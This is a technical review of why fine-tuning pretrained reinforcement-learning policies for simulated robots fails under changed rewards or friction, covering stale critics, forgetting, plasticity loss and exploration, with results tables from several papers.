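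It is also weaker for a policy that explores widely. If the car sometimes passes on the left by chance, training can make those runs more common without moving the car's usual route through the obstacle. The proof uses a strict measure of distance, under which moving even a small share of runs from one side to the other counts as a jump.

Cao and colleagues call their remedy Ease-In-Ease-Out. It first removes the penalty for touching the barrier and fine-tunes the policy on this easier task. It then restores the penalty, either by raising it in stages or by starting with a small barrier and enlarging it. In one experiment, the stages used 0.1%, 0.3%, 1%, 3%, 10%, 30% and 100% of the full penalty.

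The table gives the average number of steps, in thousands, needed to reach a target reward. A ">" means more than half the runs failed to reach the target within the limit. The Lunar Lander results are for the version that raises the penalty in stages.

| Task | From scratch | Plain fine-tuning | Ease-In-Ease-Out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, barrier size 1 | 55 | 141 | 117 |
| Navigation, barrier size 3 | 88 | >256 | 163 |
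| Navigation, barrier size 5 | 145 | 157 | 103 |
| Navigation, barrier size 7 | 77 | 241 | 112 |
| Lunar Lander, left to right | 232 | >300 | 75 |
| Lunar Lander, right to left | 163 | >300 | 38 |
| Fetch arm, left to right | >500 | >500 | 309 |
| Fetch arm, right to left | >500 | >500 | 274 |
| Ant, one leg from down to up | 2,290 | 2,059 | 1,420 |
| Feeding robot, spoon from up to down | 494 | >2,000 | 416 |

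In Lunar Lander, a craft has to land on the correct side of a barrier. Training from scratch reached the target and plain fine-tuning did not, which is clear negative transfer. The feeding robot gave the same result. In Ant, where the barrier was a range of forbidden angles for one leg, plain fine-tuning succeeded and took about as long as training from scratch.

The navigation results are less consistent. Training from scratch was the fastest method for three of the four barrier sizes. Fine-tuning failed with a barrier of size 3 but succeeded with sizes 5 and 7. With five seeds per condition and large differences between runs, the results don't establish a steady relationship between barrier size and difficulty.

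The number of homotopy classes crossed does not predict the outcome well either. Cao and colleagues tested all 12 transfers between classes in a version with two obstacles, and so four classes. Plain fine-tuning succeeded in five. One of these went from passing both obstacles on the right to passing both on the left, and it took about 40,000 steps, compared with 68,000 from scratch. The reverse transfer failed. A barrier can obstruct fine-tuning, but its presence alone does not determine whether fine-tuning succeeds.

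The step counts may also make Ease-In-Ease-Out look more efficient than it is. In the single-obstacle navigation and Fetch experiments, its runs started from policies taken from the next-to-last training stage, so the counts may leave out the training needed to reach that stage.

More exploration alone was sometimes enough for plain fine-tuning to succeed. When Cao and colleagues raised the entropy bonus from 0.01 to 0.05, plain fine-tuning on Lunar Lander went from failing within 300,000 steps to succeeding in about 113,000 in one direction and 97,000 in the other. But on navigation with a barrier of size 7, plain fine-tuning reached the target in about 241,000 steps with the smaller bonus and failed to reach it within 256,000 with the larger one. Doubling the number of network layers helped in both tasks, and on navigation it reduced the average to 69,000 steps.

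### Do barriers separate gaits?

All of these tasks changed the reward and kept the dynamics the same. A change in friction does the opposite, so the results do not carry over directly.

Some slippery-floor problems have no barrier. If a gait slips because it pushes backward too hard, gradually reducing the push should reduce the slipping, and no intermediate gait has to be worse than the first. The stuck block has no barrier either, because its speed reward stays flat as the push increases and then rises. The target solution can therefore be hard to reach even when it is in the same homotopy class as the source solution.

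Falling is a more plausible barrier. A Hopper moving at 2 metres per second earns a reward of about 3 per step, so if it falls after 100 steps of a 1,000-step episode, it misses about 2,700. If the Hopper falls with every gait between fast hopping and careful hopping, fine-tuning could stay with a poor gait that keeps it upright. HalfCheetah's episodes never end early, so if falling is the barrier, Hopper should have more trouble than HalfCheetah finding a new gait, provided their other difficulties are similar.

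The continuity assumption is also doubtful for walking. A tiny change in a leg's path can determine whether the foot catches the ground or clears it, and the motions that follow can be very different. Such a discontinuity could move a policy past a barrier or cause a fall without warning.

A version of Ease-In-Ease-Out for gaits could let the robot practise on the slick floor without ending episodes when it falls, then restore that rule later. Cao and colleagues did not test this. It might help if falls keep the robot from learning the better gait, but it would do little for a policy that never tries the right footing.

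### Reusing experience instead of the policy

If the pretrained policy explores too narrowly, one option is to discard it and keep the data from its training. *Learning and Adapting Agile Locomotion Skills by Transferring Experience* (Smith, Kew and colleagues, 2023) does this with a method called TWiRL, which trains new networks on batches drawn half from source experience and half from new experience on the target task. The underlying algorithm, a variant of SAC, can learn from actions that a different policy chose. It makes 20 updates for every new step of data.

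They tested the method on a simulated four-legged A1 robot with two skills, jumping over hurdles and walking on its hind legs. After source training, the robot had 100,000 steps, or about an hour and a half of movement, to adapt each skill to each of five changed environments: bumpy ground, an 8-degree slope, weakened motors, low gravity and an icy floor with a friction coefficient of 0.4. The reward stayed the same, so the icy floor is a direct test of a change in friction.

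With new networks and the old data, the robot relearned the skill in every case except jumping on the slope. Keeping both the pretrained weights and the data worked in all ten cases. Keeping only the weights, which is closest to ordinary fine-tuning, was significantly slower than the other two methods. Smith and colleagues report these results as learning curves averaged over three runs.

With the old data available, the new networks sometimes finished ahead of the pretrained ones, even though they started with no skill. Narrow exploration could explain this, but so could a loss of the pretrained networks' ability to learn, and the experiment does not separate the two.

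The source data came from all of source training, so it probably included clumsy early attempts as well as the finished skill. Those attempts would give the critic examples of stumbles and recoveries that the finished policy rarely produces. But the data recorded what each action did on the ordinary floor, so some of it was wrong for the new environment, and new experience has to correct those errors.

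Smith and colleagues varied the share of source data between 0 and 75%. A 50% share worked best in most cases, and including source data helped especially on ice and with weakened motors. A larger share left too little data from the target environment. The comparison on ice does not include a policy trained from scratch without source data, so it shows that source data improves fine-tuning but not whether ordinary fine-tuning was worse than training from scratch.

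Old experience helps most clearly when it contains the difficult part of the new task. Smith and colleagues supplied 50,000 steps of experience from a policy that could already stand up to help a robot learn to walk on its hind legs. On the real robot, the resulting policy averaged 12 seconds upright over five trials. A policy trained from scratch never stood up. Instead, it moved towards the goal on its knees, which earned some reward without the difficult balancing. Data from a dry floor contains no similar demonstration of walking on ice.

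### Switching between guidance and exploration

Another approach keeps the source policy as a guide and learns during training how much to rely on it. *Adaptive Policy Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Joshi and Chowdhary, 2021) presents one version, called Adapt-to-Learn. At each step, the method sets the source simulator to the robot's current state and runs the source policy from there. The robot earns an extra reward for ending up close to where the source robot would have gone.

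In simplified form, the combined reward is

$$r'_t = (1-\beta)\,r_t + \beta\,m_t$$

where $r_t$ is the ordinary reward and $m_t$ is larger when the two next states match more closely. The weight $\beta$ starts at 0.5 and changes during training. It rises when following the source brings in more reward than the task does, and falls when the task reward is larger, after both have been put on a common scale.

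On a slick floor, the extra reward guides the search towards actions that reproduce the body's movement on a dry one, which may mean compensating for a slip. This helps if careful footing can keep the body moving in much the same way. If the best gait on the slick floor is slower or has a different rhythm, the extra reward steers the search away from it until $\beta$ falls.

Joshi and Chowdhary tested Adapt-to-Learn on Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d, with changes large enough that the source policy needed more training. Averaged over five runs, it learned faster than ordinary fine-tuning and training from scratch on all three bodies, and $\beta$ moved towards following the source policy. The results are learning curves, which don't show exactly how many training steps the method saved.

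They are also weak evidence about slipping. Hopper's floor became less slippery, with its friction coefficient rising from 1.0 to 2.0. HalfCheetah's floor coefficient fell from 0.4 to 0.1, but its gravity, mass and damping changed at the same time. MuJoCo uses the larger friction coefficient of two touching surfaces, so the slicker floor would have had less effect if HalfCheetah's feet kept a higher coefficient. Walker2d's feet lost about half their friction, but its body also became 50% denser.

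Another test disabled the HalfCheetah's front leg, so the source gait was no longer a good guide. $\beta$ fell close to zero, which left the method relying almost entirely on the target reward and the policy's own exploration. Performance dipped slightly at first, but Adapt-to-Learn still did better overall than ordinary fine-tuning and training from scratch. The method can stop an unsuitable source gait from holding the policy back, but the policy still has to try the missing behaviour before training can reinforce it.

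## Other reasons a pretrained policy learns badly

Fine-tuning can also fail even when the source reward taught everything the target task needs. The critic's value estimates may be wrong for the new task, the policy may lose useful skills before it can use them, or the network may have become harder to train. Any of these can produce the same poor learning curve as a missing behaviour.

### A critic fitted to the old task

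A pretrained critic predicts the returns that the source policy earned on the source task. Many algorithms score an action partly by the critic's value for the state it leads to. In its simplest form, the score is

$$\hat{A} = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

where $s$ is the current state and $s'$ is the next one. Suppose a critic trained on a dry floor gives the current state a value of 200, the state after a long stride 210, and the state after a short stride 200. If each stride earns a reward of 2 and $\gamma$ is 0.99, the long stride scores 9.9 and the short one 0. On a wet floor, where the long stride ends in a slip, the true values of the two next states might be 150 and 190. Until the critic learns this, training makes the worse stride more likely.

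PPO usually blends this one-step score with scores that use the actual rewards from more steps, which reduces the error but does not remove it. The critic keeps learning, but by the time its estimates are accurate, the policy may have changed a great deal.

Lee, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *ADEPT*, describe a collapse that was only partly caused by a stale critic. They trained a simulated robot arm with a four-fingered hand to grasp simple objects, lift them and turn them to a chosen position. The target task was to insert a peg into a hole, with 50 levels of difficulty. The pretrained policy could already handle level 20 reliably, but ordinary PPO fine-tuning cut its success at that level to 0% within a few updates.

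The reward, the contacts and the observations had all changed, so Lee and colleagues added several safeguards. They trained a new policy network to imitate the old policy using the new observations. They then froze this policy while a new critic learned to predict its returns on the target task, a step called critic warm-up. When they resumed PPO, they made the learning rate, which sets the size of each change to the weights, 100 times smaller. They also set a tighter limit on how far each update could shift the policy's action probabilities.

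They tested the safeguards by removing them, with five runs per version:

| Version | Runs that reached the final level | Success during training | Average time to final level |
|---|---|---|---|
| All safeguards | 5 of 5 | 46% | 19.9 hours |
| Looser limit on updates | 5 of 5 | 47% | 17.6 hours |
| No imitation | 4 of 5 | 39% | 35.2 hours |
| No critic warm-up | 4 of 5 | 28% | 20.2 hours |
| No imitation or warm-up | 0 of 5 | 27%, at an easier level | stalled |
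| Original learning rate | 0 of 5 | 0% | collapsed |

The success figures are the number of simulated robots in a successful state at one moment. Over whole episodes, the finished policies succeeded 85% of the time.

The smaller learning rate mattered most. Without it, every run collapsed, even with imitation and a warmed-up critic, so a stale critic alone cannot explain the failure. A penalty for departing from the pretrained policy did not fix training at either learning rate. With the smaller learning rate, warming up the critic added about 18 percentage points to the success rate. An accurate critic therefore helps at the start of fine-tuning, but these results don't show whether an old critic is worse than an untrained one.

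In another target task, placing a plate in a dish rack, the same method taught the robot behaviour that pretraining had not. The plate was larger and flatter than any of the training objects, and none of the pretrained grasps worked on it. Through fine-tuning, the robot learned a successful grasp and a way to flip plates that started upside down. The pretrained policy already reached for the plate and tried plausible grasps, so fine-tuning had something to improve. Someone who saw only the original collapse to 0% could easily have blamed the source task, when the fault was in the fine-tuning method.

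*Do You Really Need to Pretrain Q-Functions for Online RL Fine-Tuning?* (Dong, Polonsky and colleagues, 2026) compared pretrained and randomly initialised critics on six simulated manipulation tasks, starting from the same pretrained policy. The critics were Q-functions, which estimate the return from taking a particular action in a particular state. Pretraining the Q-function brought little or no benefit, and on several tasks it made learning worse. Any early lead it gave disappeared with further training.

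The value of an action depends on what the policy does next. If a walking policy always topples out of a crouch, its Q-function will give crouching a low value, even though a policy that can walk in a crouch would earn far more reward from the same first move. Dong and colleagues found this kind of mismatch even when the pretrained policy succeeded almost every time. They also tried three ways of fitting the Q-function to a better policy using only recorded data, and none helped.

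Data from a single policy also contains little variety, so a Q-function trained on it learns which states are good but much less about which actions are good. Dong and colleagues addressed this by collecting experience from several policies trained on the same data. This improved fine-tuning by an average of 26% over ordinary Q-function pretraining.

In these experiments the task stayed the same, and the policies had learned by imitating experts. A change in friction or reward would add another source of error to an old critic. Discarding the critic is therefore an easy test that usually does little harm, provided the new one trains for a while before it is used to update the policy.

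### Skills that fade before the policy can use them

A policy network uses the same weights in many different states, so an update that improves its actions in one state can make them worse in another. Ordinary training corrects this whenever the policy returns to the second state. If fine-tuning rarely reaches that state at first, the errors accumulate.

*Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (Wołczyk, Cupiał et al., 2024) describes this by dividing the target task's states into "close" ones, which the agent meets early in training, and "far" ones, which it reaches only after learning to get through the close ones. In what the paper calls a state coverage gap, the pretrained policy is good in far states but has never learned the close ones. In an imperfect cloning gap, the policy is a slightly flawed copy of one that works everywhere, and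 small mistakes in close states keep it from getting further.

One of their examples is simple enough to work through by hand. An agent walks right along a line to collect an apple, then walks left to bring it home. It observes $-c$ on the way out and $+c$ on the way back, and it steps right with probability

$$P(\text{right}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w\,o + b)}}$$

where $o$ is the observation and training adjusts $w$ and $b$. Pretraining covers only the walk home.

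Suppose $c$ is 0.1, so the two phases look almost the same. If pretraining starts with both parameters at zero and continues until the agent steps left 95% of the time on the way home, nearly all the change goes into $b$. The agent then also steps left about 95% of the time on the way out, when it should step right. Training on the outward walk alone can correct this, but the agent loses the skill it learned in pretraining. By the time it steps right 95% of the time on the way out, it also steps right about 94% of the time on the way home. If $c$ is 1, the phases differ enough that training on the outward walk doesn't change how the agent walks home.

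Wołczyk and colleagues found the same pattern in experiments with this game. Forgetting was worse when $c$ was small. It was also worse when the apple was further away, because the agent took longer to reach the second phase.

They then tested large networks. In NetHack, a game set in a randomly generated dungeon, the pretrained policy had learned by imitating a strong rule-based program. The policy scored a little over 5,000 points but rarely left the first level, so the deeper levels were its far states. The table gives average scores after further training, with methods that try to preserve the pretrained policy in different ways.

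| Training | What it adds | Score |
|---|---|---|
| From scratch | nothing | 776 |
| Plain fine-tuning | nothing | 647 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | a penalty for changing weights that mattered to the old policy | 3,976 |
| Behavioural cloning | a penalty for acting differently in stored states | 7,610 |
| Kickstarting | a penalty for acting differently in states the agent now visits | 10,588 |

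Plain fine-tuning lost almost 90% of the pretrained policy's score and ended with a lower score than training from scratch. A stale critic probably doesn't explain this, because Wołczyk and colleagues trained the critic for 500 million steps, with the rest of the network frozen, before fine-tuning began. They also switched off the entropy bonus in the runs with added penalties, so the penalties may not account for the whole difference between those runs and plain fine-tuning.

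In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, an agent was pretrained on Room 7 and the rooms after it, then fine-tuned on the whole game from the first room. Its success rate in Room 7 fell sharply while it learned the earlier rooms. After about 20 million steps, it began to reach Room 7 again and its success rate there recovered partly, but never fully. With behavioural cloning, the rate stayed close to its original level throughout fine-tuning.

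The robotic experiment most clearly separates forgetting from a missing behaviour. A simulated arm had to hammer in a nail, push an object, pull out a peg and push another object around a wall, all in one episode. The pretrained policy had a 100% success rate on the last two stages but had never seen the first two. During plain fine-tuning, it lost its skill at the later stages before it could reach them. After 100,000 steps, its success rate at pushing the object around the wall was zero, and overall it learned no faster than a policy trained from scratch. With behavioural cloning, the arm completed all four stages in 80% of attempts.

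Source training had taught exactly the skills the last two stages needed, yet the learning curve made pretraining look useless. When the agent eventually relearned the wall task, it assigned lower probabilities to the original policy's actions than before, so it had found a different solution instead of recovering the old one. Forgetting also persisted with networks of different sizes.

A similar problem could affect a walking robot that starts on ice and must cross it to reach dry ground. While it learns to cross the ice, it could forget how to run on dry ground. Forgetting is a less obvious explanation for poor learning when the whole floor is slippery, although a robot that keeps falling at the start may lose skills that it uses only at speed.

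Methods that preserve the old policy can also preserve its faults. If a gait learned on a dry floor slips because it pushes too hard, a penalty for changing the gait makes the slipping harder to correct. Wołczyk and colleagues found that kickstarting failed completely in Montezuma's Revenge and the robotic task because it pulled the agent towards the old policy's actions even in close states, where that policy had no useful skill. A penalty works best when it applies only to states where the old behaviour is still right, but those states can be hard to identify.

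### Networks that become harder to train

A network can also lose some of its ability to learn anything new. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes this loss of plasticity from forgetting, which is poor performance on old examples. In its experiments, many units in networks that had lost plasticity had become dormant (almost never active), and the weights had often grown large.

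The clearest test compares a previously trained network with a fresh one on the same problem. Dohare and colleagues did this with an image classifier that learned five new classes at a time while still training on all the earlier ones. Earlier training helped up to 40 classes, where the classifier was more accurate than a network trained from scratch on the same images. By 100 classes, it was 5% less accurate than the fresh network.

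For walking, the usual test is the Slippery Ant benchmark, which periodically changes the friction and has several versions. An earlier preprint, *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024), used a much wider range of friction than later work. *Calibrated Partial Resets* (McCutcheon, Chatzaroulas and Fallah, 2026) used the later range but changed the friction less often.

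| Version | Simulator | Friction coefficient | Steps between changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preprint by Dohare and colleagues | PyBullet | 0.0001 to 10,000 | 10 million |
| Later version, as used by Grieco and colleagues | MuJoCo | 0.02 to 2 | 2 million |
| McCutcheon and colleagues | Brax | 0.02 to 2 | 20 million |

The preprint draws friction log-uniformly, which makes each tenfold range equally likely, so only a quarter of its draws fall between 0.02 and 2. Many of the others make the floor almost frictionless or so grippy that more friction would barely matter. Scores from different versions are not comparable, because the simulators also differ in rewards and dynamics.

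In the version with changes every 2 million steps, Dohare and colleagues found that standard PPO performed well until the first change in friction and then got worse with each new floor. They averaged the results over 100 runs. Adding L2 regularisation, which keeps pulling the weights towards zero, largely prevented the decline. So did combining it with continual backpropagation, which regularly gives a few of the least-used units new random weights.

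Even when Dohare and colleagues kept the floor's friction constant, PPO improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed. After 20 million steps, the Ant was failing in every episode, and most of the network's units were dormant. Long training on a single source task can therefore damage a policy before anyone moves it to another task.

A full reset of a unit can itself disrupt a working gait. McCutcheon and colleagues tried gentler resets, which move every unit's incoming weights a small part of the way towards new random values:

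$$w \leftarrow (1-r)\,w + r\,\xi, \qquad r = \rho\,\min\!\left(\frac{2}{1+e^{16(u-1)}},\; 1\right)$$

Here $\xi$ is a new random weight and $u$ measures how strongly the unit takes part in learning, relative to its layer's average. In Slippery Ant, $\rho$ is 0.015, so a unit at or below the average moves 1.5% of the way towards its new weights at each reset, while a unit 20% above the average moves about 0.12%. The method also shrinks the unit's outgoing weights by the same fraction.

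They trained each method for 400 million steps, with 20 friction levels and 15 random seeds. Each score below is the average of the middle half of the runs.

| Method | Peak return | Final return |
|---|---|---|
| PPO with the standard Adam optimiser | 8,034 | −1,921 |
| Small random changes and shrinkage for all weights | 7,812 | −341 |
| Continual backpropagation | 7,495 | 5,643 |
| Calibrated partial resets | 8,380 | 7,494 |

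McCutcheon and colleagues counted a run as collapsed if it stayed at least 8,000 points below an earlier peak for at least 4 million steps. No run with partial resets collapsed, even when they lowered the threshold to 4,000 points. Collecting more experience before each update also delayed the collapse of ordinary PPO, so noisy updates caused part of the damage.

Lost plasticity is less likely to explain why a short, single transfer fails. On ten manipulation tasks trained separately for 2 million steps, McCutcheon and colleagues found that the ordinary optimiser did about as well as partial resets. Dohare and colleagues note that plasticity loss may not occur over a few tasks. It becomes more plausible when the source policy has trained for tens of millions of steps or has already moved between several tasks.

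### When lost plasticity is really narrow exploration

Grieco and colleagues offer a different explanation for the results on Slippery Ant. PPO usually draws each action from a normal distribution whose standard deviation, $\sigma$, tends to shrink during training. As $\sigma$ shrinks, the policy explores less and its updates become less stable.

The gradient of an action's log-probability with respect to the policy's mean action $\mu$ is

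$$\frac{a-\mu}{\sigma^2}$$

The typical distance between $a$ and $\mu$ is about $\sigma$, so the typical gradient is about $1/\sigma$. If $\sigma$ falls from 0.5 to 0.05, the gradient grows tenfold. Grieco and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild conditions, the sharpest curvature of PPO's objective grows at least as fast as $1/\sigma^2$, a hundredfold increase here. A learning rate that worked early in training can then overshoot. This could be one reason *ADEPT* needed a much smaller learning rate for fine-tuning.

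In Slippery Ant, PPO's reward collapsed as $\sigma$ did, while L2 regularisation kept $\sigma$ larger. Grieco and colleagues trained PPO without L2 regularisation but made $\sigma$ follow the values recorded in a regularised run. It earned a similar reward to L2-regularised PPO. The two were equal when the final policies ran without exploration noise, and continual backpropagation scored about 20% lower. Shrinking the learning rate in proportion to $\sigma^2$ also prevented the collapse, but the reward levelled off slightly above 2,000, compared with about 4,000 for the better methods. The smaller updates kept the policy stable but did not give it enough variety to adapt.

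Grieco and colleagues conclude that $\sigma$ alone can fully explain the success of these methods. The evidence is strong on Slippery Ant, but it does not cover all loss of plasticity, because image classifiers also lose plasticity and have no exploration noise. In Dohare and colleagues' preprint, a network's accuracy at telling pairs of image classes apart fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th.

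Wider exploration also helped a pretrained policy adapt to a locked joint. Grieco and colleagues trained a simulated Franka arm to reach target positions, then locked its first joint and continued training. With $\sigma$ reset to 1 at the start of fine-tuning, the policy solved the new task within 100 iterations and did much better than policies trained with three settings of the entropy bonus. On a real arm with 50 targets, the reset policy averaged a score of 0.045, while the others averaged between −0.013 and −0.009. The real-arm test used only one trained policy per method, but the simulation used 30 seeds.

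That experiment is close to the problem of a missing behaviour, because the arm had never needed to reach without its first joint. Wider exploration let it learn how. Source training had also included regular resets of $\sigma$, so the pretrained networks may have been easier to adapt than ordinary ones.

### Telling the causes apart

Several of these causes can occur together, so a remedy that works does not always reveal which one was responsible. For example, a fresh network may outperform the pretrained one because its weights are easier to train or because it explores more widely. A cleaner comparison is to train a fresh network to imitate the pretrained policy, then fine-tune both with the same exploration noise and newly trained critics. If the copy learns better, the old weights are probably the cause. The imitation step in *ADEPT* supplied fresh weights but also introduced new observations,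 so its benefit could have come from either.

A lower score on re-running the source task does not prove harmful forgetting, since a gait suited to a wet floor may be slower on a dry one. The loss matters if the target task still needs the old skill. Wołczyk and colleagues checked this in NetHack by starting agents from 200 saved games at each of two deeper levels, which tested skills that the agents could not yet reach on their own.

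If a policy starts to show a behaviour when it explores more widely, and its return then rises, this suggests that the behaviour was missing. If nothing changes, the behaviour may still be missing, because a barrier between gaits can keep even a more varied policy from finding it.

| Cause | Identifying sign | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Missing behaviour | The policy keeps its old skills but almost never tries the new behaviour | Widen exploration and see whether the behaviour appears and the return rises |
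| Stale critic | Return drops in the first few updates, and the critic's predictions are far from the actual returns | Reset the critic and train it with the policy frozen, then resume fine-tuning |
| Forgetting | Skills fade in states that fine-tuning rarely visits | Re-run the source task, or start from saved later states, at several points in fine-tuning |
| Lost plasticity | Many units are dormant, weights are large, and each new task is harder to learn than the last | Start a fresh network on the target task, ideally after it has imitated the old policy |

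## What locomotion benchmarks measure before and after fine-tuning

Researchers have tested pretrained locomotion policies both zero-shot and after fine-tuning. The best-known zero-shot results date from 2018 to 2021, so they don't show the limits of current algorithms.

### Early zero-shot tests

Packer, Gao and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built three versions of each of six simulated tasks, including Hopper and HalfCheetah. The default version kept the physical parameters fixed. The random version drew new values for every episode from a range around the defaults, and the extreme version drew them from just outside that range. For Hopper and HalfCheetah, friction was 0.8 in the default version, between 0.5 and 1.1 in the random one, and either 0.2 to 0.5 or 1.1 to 1.4 in the extreme one. Motor power and body density also varied. An episode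 counted as a success if the robot walked 20 metres.

"Default" performance means training and testing on the default version, and "interpolation" means training and testing on the random one. "Extrapolation" combines the three cases in which the test goes beyond the training range:

$$\text{extrapolation} = \sqrt[3]{S_{DR}\; S_{DE}\; S_{RE}}$$

Here $S_{DR}$ is the success rate of a policy trained on the default version and tested on the random one, and $E$ stands for the extreme version. One very low success rate lowers this score sharply. Success rates of 60%, 40% and 2% give a score of about 17%, although their ordinary average is 34%.

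These are the success rates, in per cent, for PPO and for advantage actor-critic (A2C), an older policy-gradient algorithm, both with simple networks that had no memory:

| Algorithm and tasks | Default | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2C, all six tasks | 78.1 | 76.6 | 63.7 |
| PPO, all six tasks | 78.2 | 70.6 | 48.4 |
| PPO, Hopper only | 85.5 | 39.7 | 10.4 |

The two algorithms did equally well on the default tasks but differed by 15 points in extrapolation. The rewards and environments were the same, so the choice of algorithm alone can change how a policy behaves outside its training conditions.

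Scores fall steeply on Hopper partly because Packer and colleagues chose the ranges by hand so that a policy trained on the default version would struggle in the random version and fail in the extreme one. The scores are useful for comparing algorithms, but they are weak evidence of how often an ordinary change of floor would make a gait fail. The tests may not involve floor friction at all, because the paper describes the friction parameter as the sliding friction of the joints.

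Zhao and colleagues also changed mass, wind, friction and gravity at the same time. Their PPO policies for Walker2d scored an average of about 3,725 under normal physics and 2,462, about a third less, under the largest shift they tabulate.

Their finding that higher training returns tend to go with worse robustness is based on more than the comparisons for changed physics. They tested five bodies under four kinds of disturbance: noisy observations, noisy actions, physics that fluctuates from step to step, and a lasting change in physics. The correlation was negative in 18 of the 20 combinations. But each comparison included only seven variants of PPO, so a correlation must exceed about 0.75 in absolute value to be significant at the 5% level. Three do, all with noisy observations or actions. For a lasting change of floor, the data support the claim that training return is an unreliable guide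 to robustness, but not that a high return reduces it.

In a learning curve for Walker2d, training return and robustness rose together at first, but then robustness declined while training return kept rising. A policy saved partway through source training might therefore transfer better than the finished one.

### The same reward, with and without a fall

In *Generalization in Transfer Learning*, Ada, Ugur and Akin (2021) tested saved policies of this kind on Humanoid. They kept the reward and the body unchanged, raised the ground's friction coefficient from 1 to 3.5, and ran the policies without further training.

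Their main change was to a setting in PPO called the clipping parameter, $\varepsilon$. For each recorded action, PPO compares how likely the action is under the updated policy with how likely it was under the policy that collected the data. If $\rho$ is that ratio and $\hat A$ is the action's score, PPO maximises the average of

$$\min\big(\rho \hat A,\; \text{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A\big)$$

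A well-scoring action stops contributing to the update once its likelihood has risen by more than a fraction $\varepsilon$. This limit is 10% when $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 but only 1% when it is 0.01, so the smaller value leaves far more of the data unused in each round of PPO.

On the grippier floor, a policy trained with $\varepsilon$ at 0.01 for 1,500 iterations averaged 8,283 points, while one trained with $\varepsilon$ at 0.1 for 300 iterations averaged 1,078. Humanoid gives 5 points for each step the robot stays up, so 1,078 points equals the reward for staying up about 215 steps of a 1,000-step episode. The second policy probably fell early in most episodes.

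Both policies learned from the same reward on the same floor, so the difference between them must come from the optimiser's settings, the stopping point or luck. Luck is hard to rule out because the reported spreads (24 and 336 points) measure variation across 32 test environments, not across repeated training runs. Training a second pair of policies could have produced a very different gap.

The best point to stop source training also depended on the target task. Ada and colleagues built a humanoid that carries a box weighing an eighth as much as its body in its right hand. Returns on that task fell once source training went past about 1,200 iterations, but on the high-friction floor the last snapshot, taken at 1,500 iterations, did well. They suggest choosing a snapshot by testing it on tasks between the source and the target, which works only if someone knows roughly how the target will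 differ.

### Policies that suit almost any friction level

*Model-Based Transfer Learning for Contextual Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports the most favourable results for friction. It varies HalfCheetah's friction across 100 levels, from 0.1 to 10 times the default. The scores below are returns rescaled to between 0 and 1 at each level, then averaged over all levels.

| Training | Average score |
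|---|---|
| A separate policy for every level | 0.67 |
| One policy for all levels, with the friction coefficient as an input | 0.72 |
| Policies for 15 random levels, using the best one for each target | 0.93 |
| Policies for 15 levels chosen by the paper's method | 0.94 |
| Levels chosen with full knowledge of how every policy transfers | 0.97 |

Policies transferred from another friction level did much better than policies trained on the target level. Training at a different friction level is unlikely to be better preparation. More likely, some training runs turned out far better than others, and choosing the best of 15 policies picked out the good runs. One to three well-chosen policies were enough to beat the results in the first two rows.

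The difference between two friction levels also had a correlation close to zero with how much performance a policy lost when moved from one to the other. For this body, the quality of the training run seems to have mattered more than the friction level used in training.

The average may be a weaker measure of performance on slippery floors than it seems. A hundred friction levels spaced 0.1 apart, from 0.1 to 10, would put 90 above the default and only 9 below it. A set of policies that scored 0.98 at the default and above, but only 0.5 on the nine slippery levels, would still average about 0.94.

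### Why friction results disagree

Reducing friction can make a robot's feet slip. Increasing it never makes a gripping foot slip, but it can trip the robot by catching a foot that used to drag or slide forward. The humanoid result at 3.5 times normal friction is therefore no evidence of how the robot would walk on a wet floor.

The effect of a change in friction depends on the gait. Hopper loses much of its return under cuts in friction that HalfCheetah tolerates, so researchers who test only HalfCheetah will tend to conclude that reducing friction is harmless.

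A change to the simulator's settings may also fail to change the grip, because MuJoCo uses the larger of the two surfaces' coefficients unless one surface has priority. Some examples with equal priorities show what happens when an experimenter changes the floor and leaves the foot alone:

| Foot | Floor, before and after | Contact, before and after | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 → 0.4 | 1.0 → 1.0 | none |
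| 1.9 | 1.0 → 1.5 | 1.9 → 1.9 | none |
| 0.7 | 1.0 → 0.4 | 1.0 → 0.7 | half the intended cut |
| 1.0 | 1.0 → 3.5 | 1.0 → 3.5 | full |

If neither the foot nor the floor has priority, changing the floor's coefficient has no effect when the foot's coefficient is at least as high as both the old and new floor values. If one of them has priority, a change to the floor's coefficient always takes effect when it is the floor and never when it is the foot. In a simulator that multiplied the two coefficients, every change would have an effect.

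With equal priorities, large increases in the floor's friction take effect under this rule, but decreases tend not to. A benchmark that changed only the floor could therefore give excellent robustness scores for slippery conditions it never produced. An easy check is to rest a block with the foot's coefficient on the floor and tilt the floor. At a true contact coefficient of 0.4, the block starts to slide at about 22 degrees. If it is still at rest at 30 degrees, the change has not worked.

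### Fine-tuning through a sequence of altered bodies

Gaya and colleagues report the fullest set of fine-tuning results with a from-scratch baseline. They trained policies on sequences of tasks in Brax. Within a sequence, the reward formula stays the same while the robot's body, gravity, friction or the wiring of its sensors and motors changes. HalfCheetah and Ant go through four tasks twice, with 1 million steps on each. Humanoid goes through four tasks once, with 2 million steps on each.

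After each task, the researchers saved a copy of the fine-tuned policy, so later forgetting could not affect its score. They divided every score by the score of a network trained from scratch. The figures below are averages over ten random seeds, with standard deviations.

| Body and tasks | Fine-tuned copies | From scratch |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah: big feet, low gravity, heavy torso, slick floor | 1.25 ± 0.24 | 1.00 ± 0.10 |
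| HalfCheetah: heavy torso in high gravity, low gravity, faulty sensors, slick floor with big feet | 1.39 ± 0.34 | 1.00 ± 0.15 |
| HalfCheetah: normal, reversed actions | 0.98 ± 0.12 | 1.00 ± 0.29 |
| HalfCheetah: small feet, low gravity, heavy torso in high gravity, small feet in low gravity | 1.01 ± 0.09 | 1.00 ± 0.05 |
| Ant: normal, big feet, slick floor, low gravity | 1.36 ± 0.26 | 1.00 ± 0.17 |
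| Ant: a different pair of legs disabled in each task | 0.83 ± 0.12 | 1.00 ± 0.08 |
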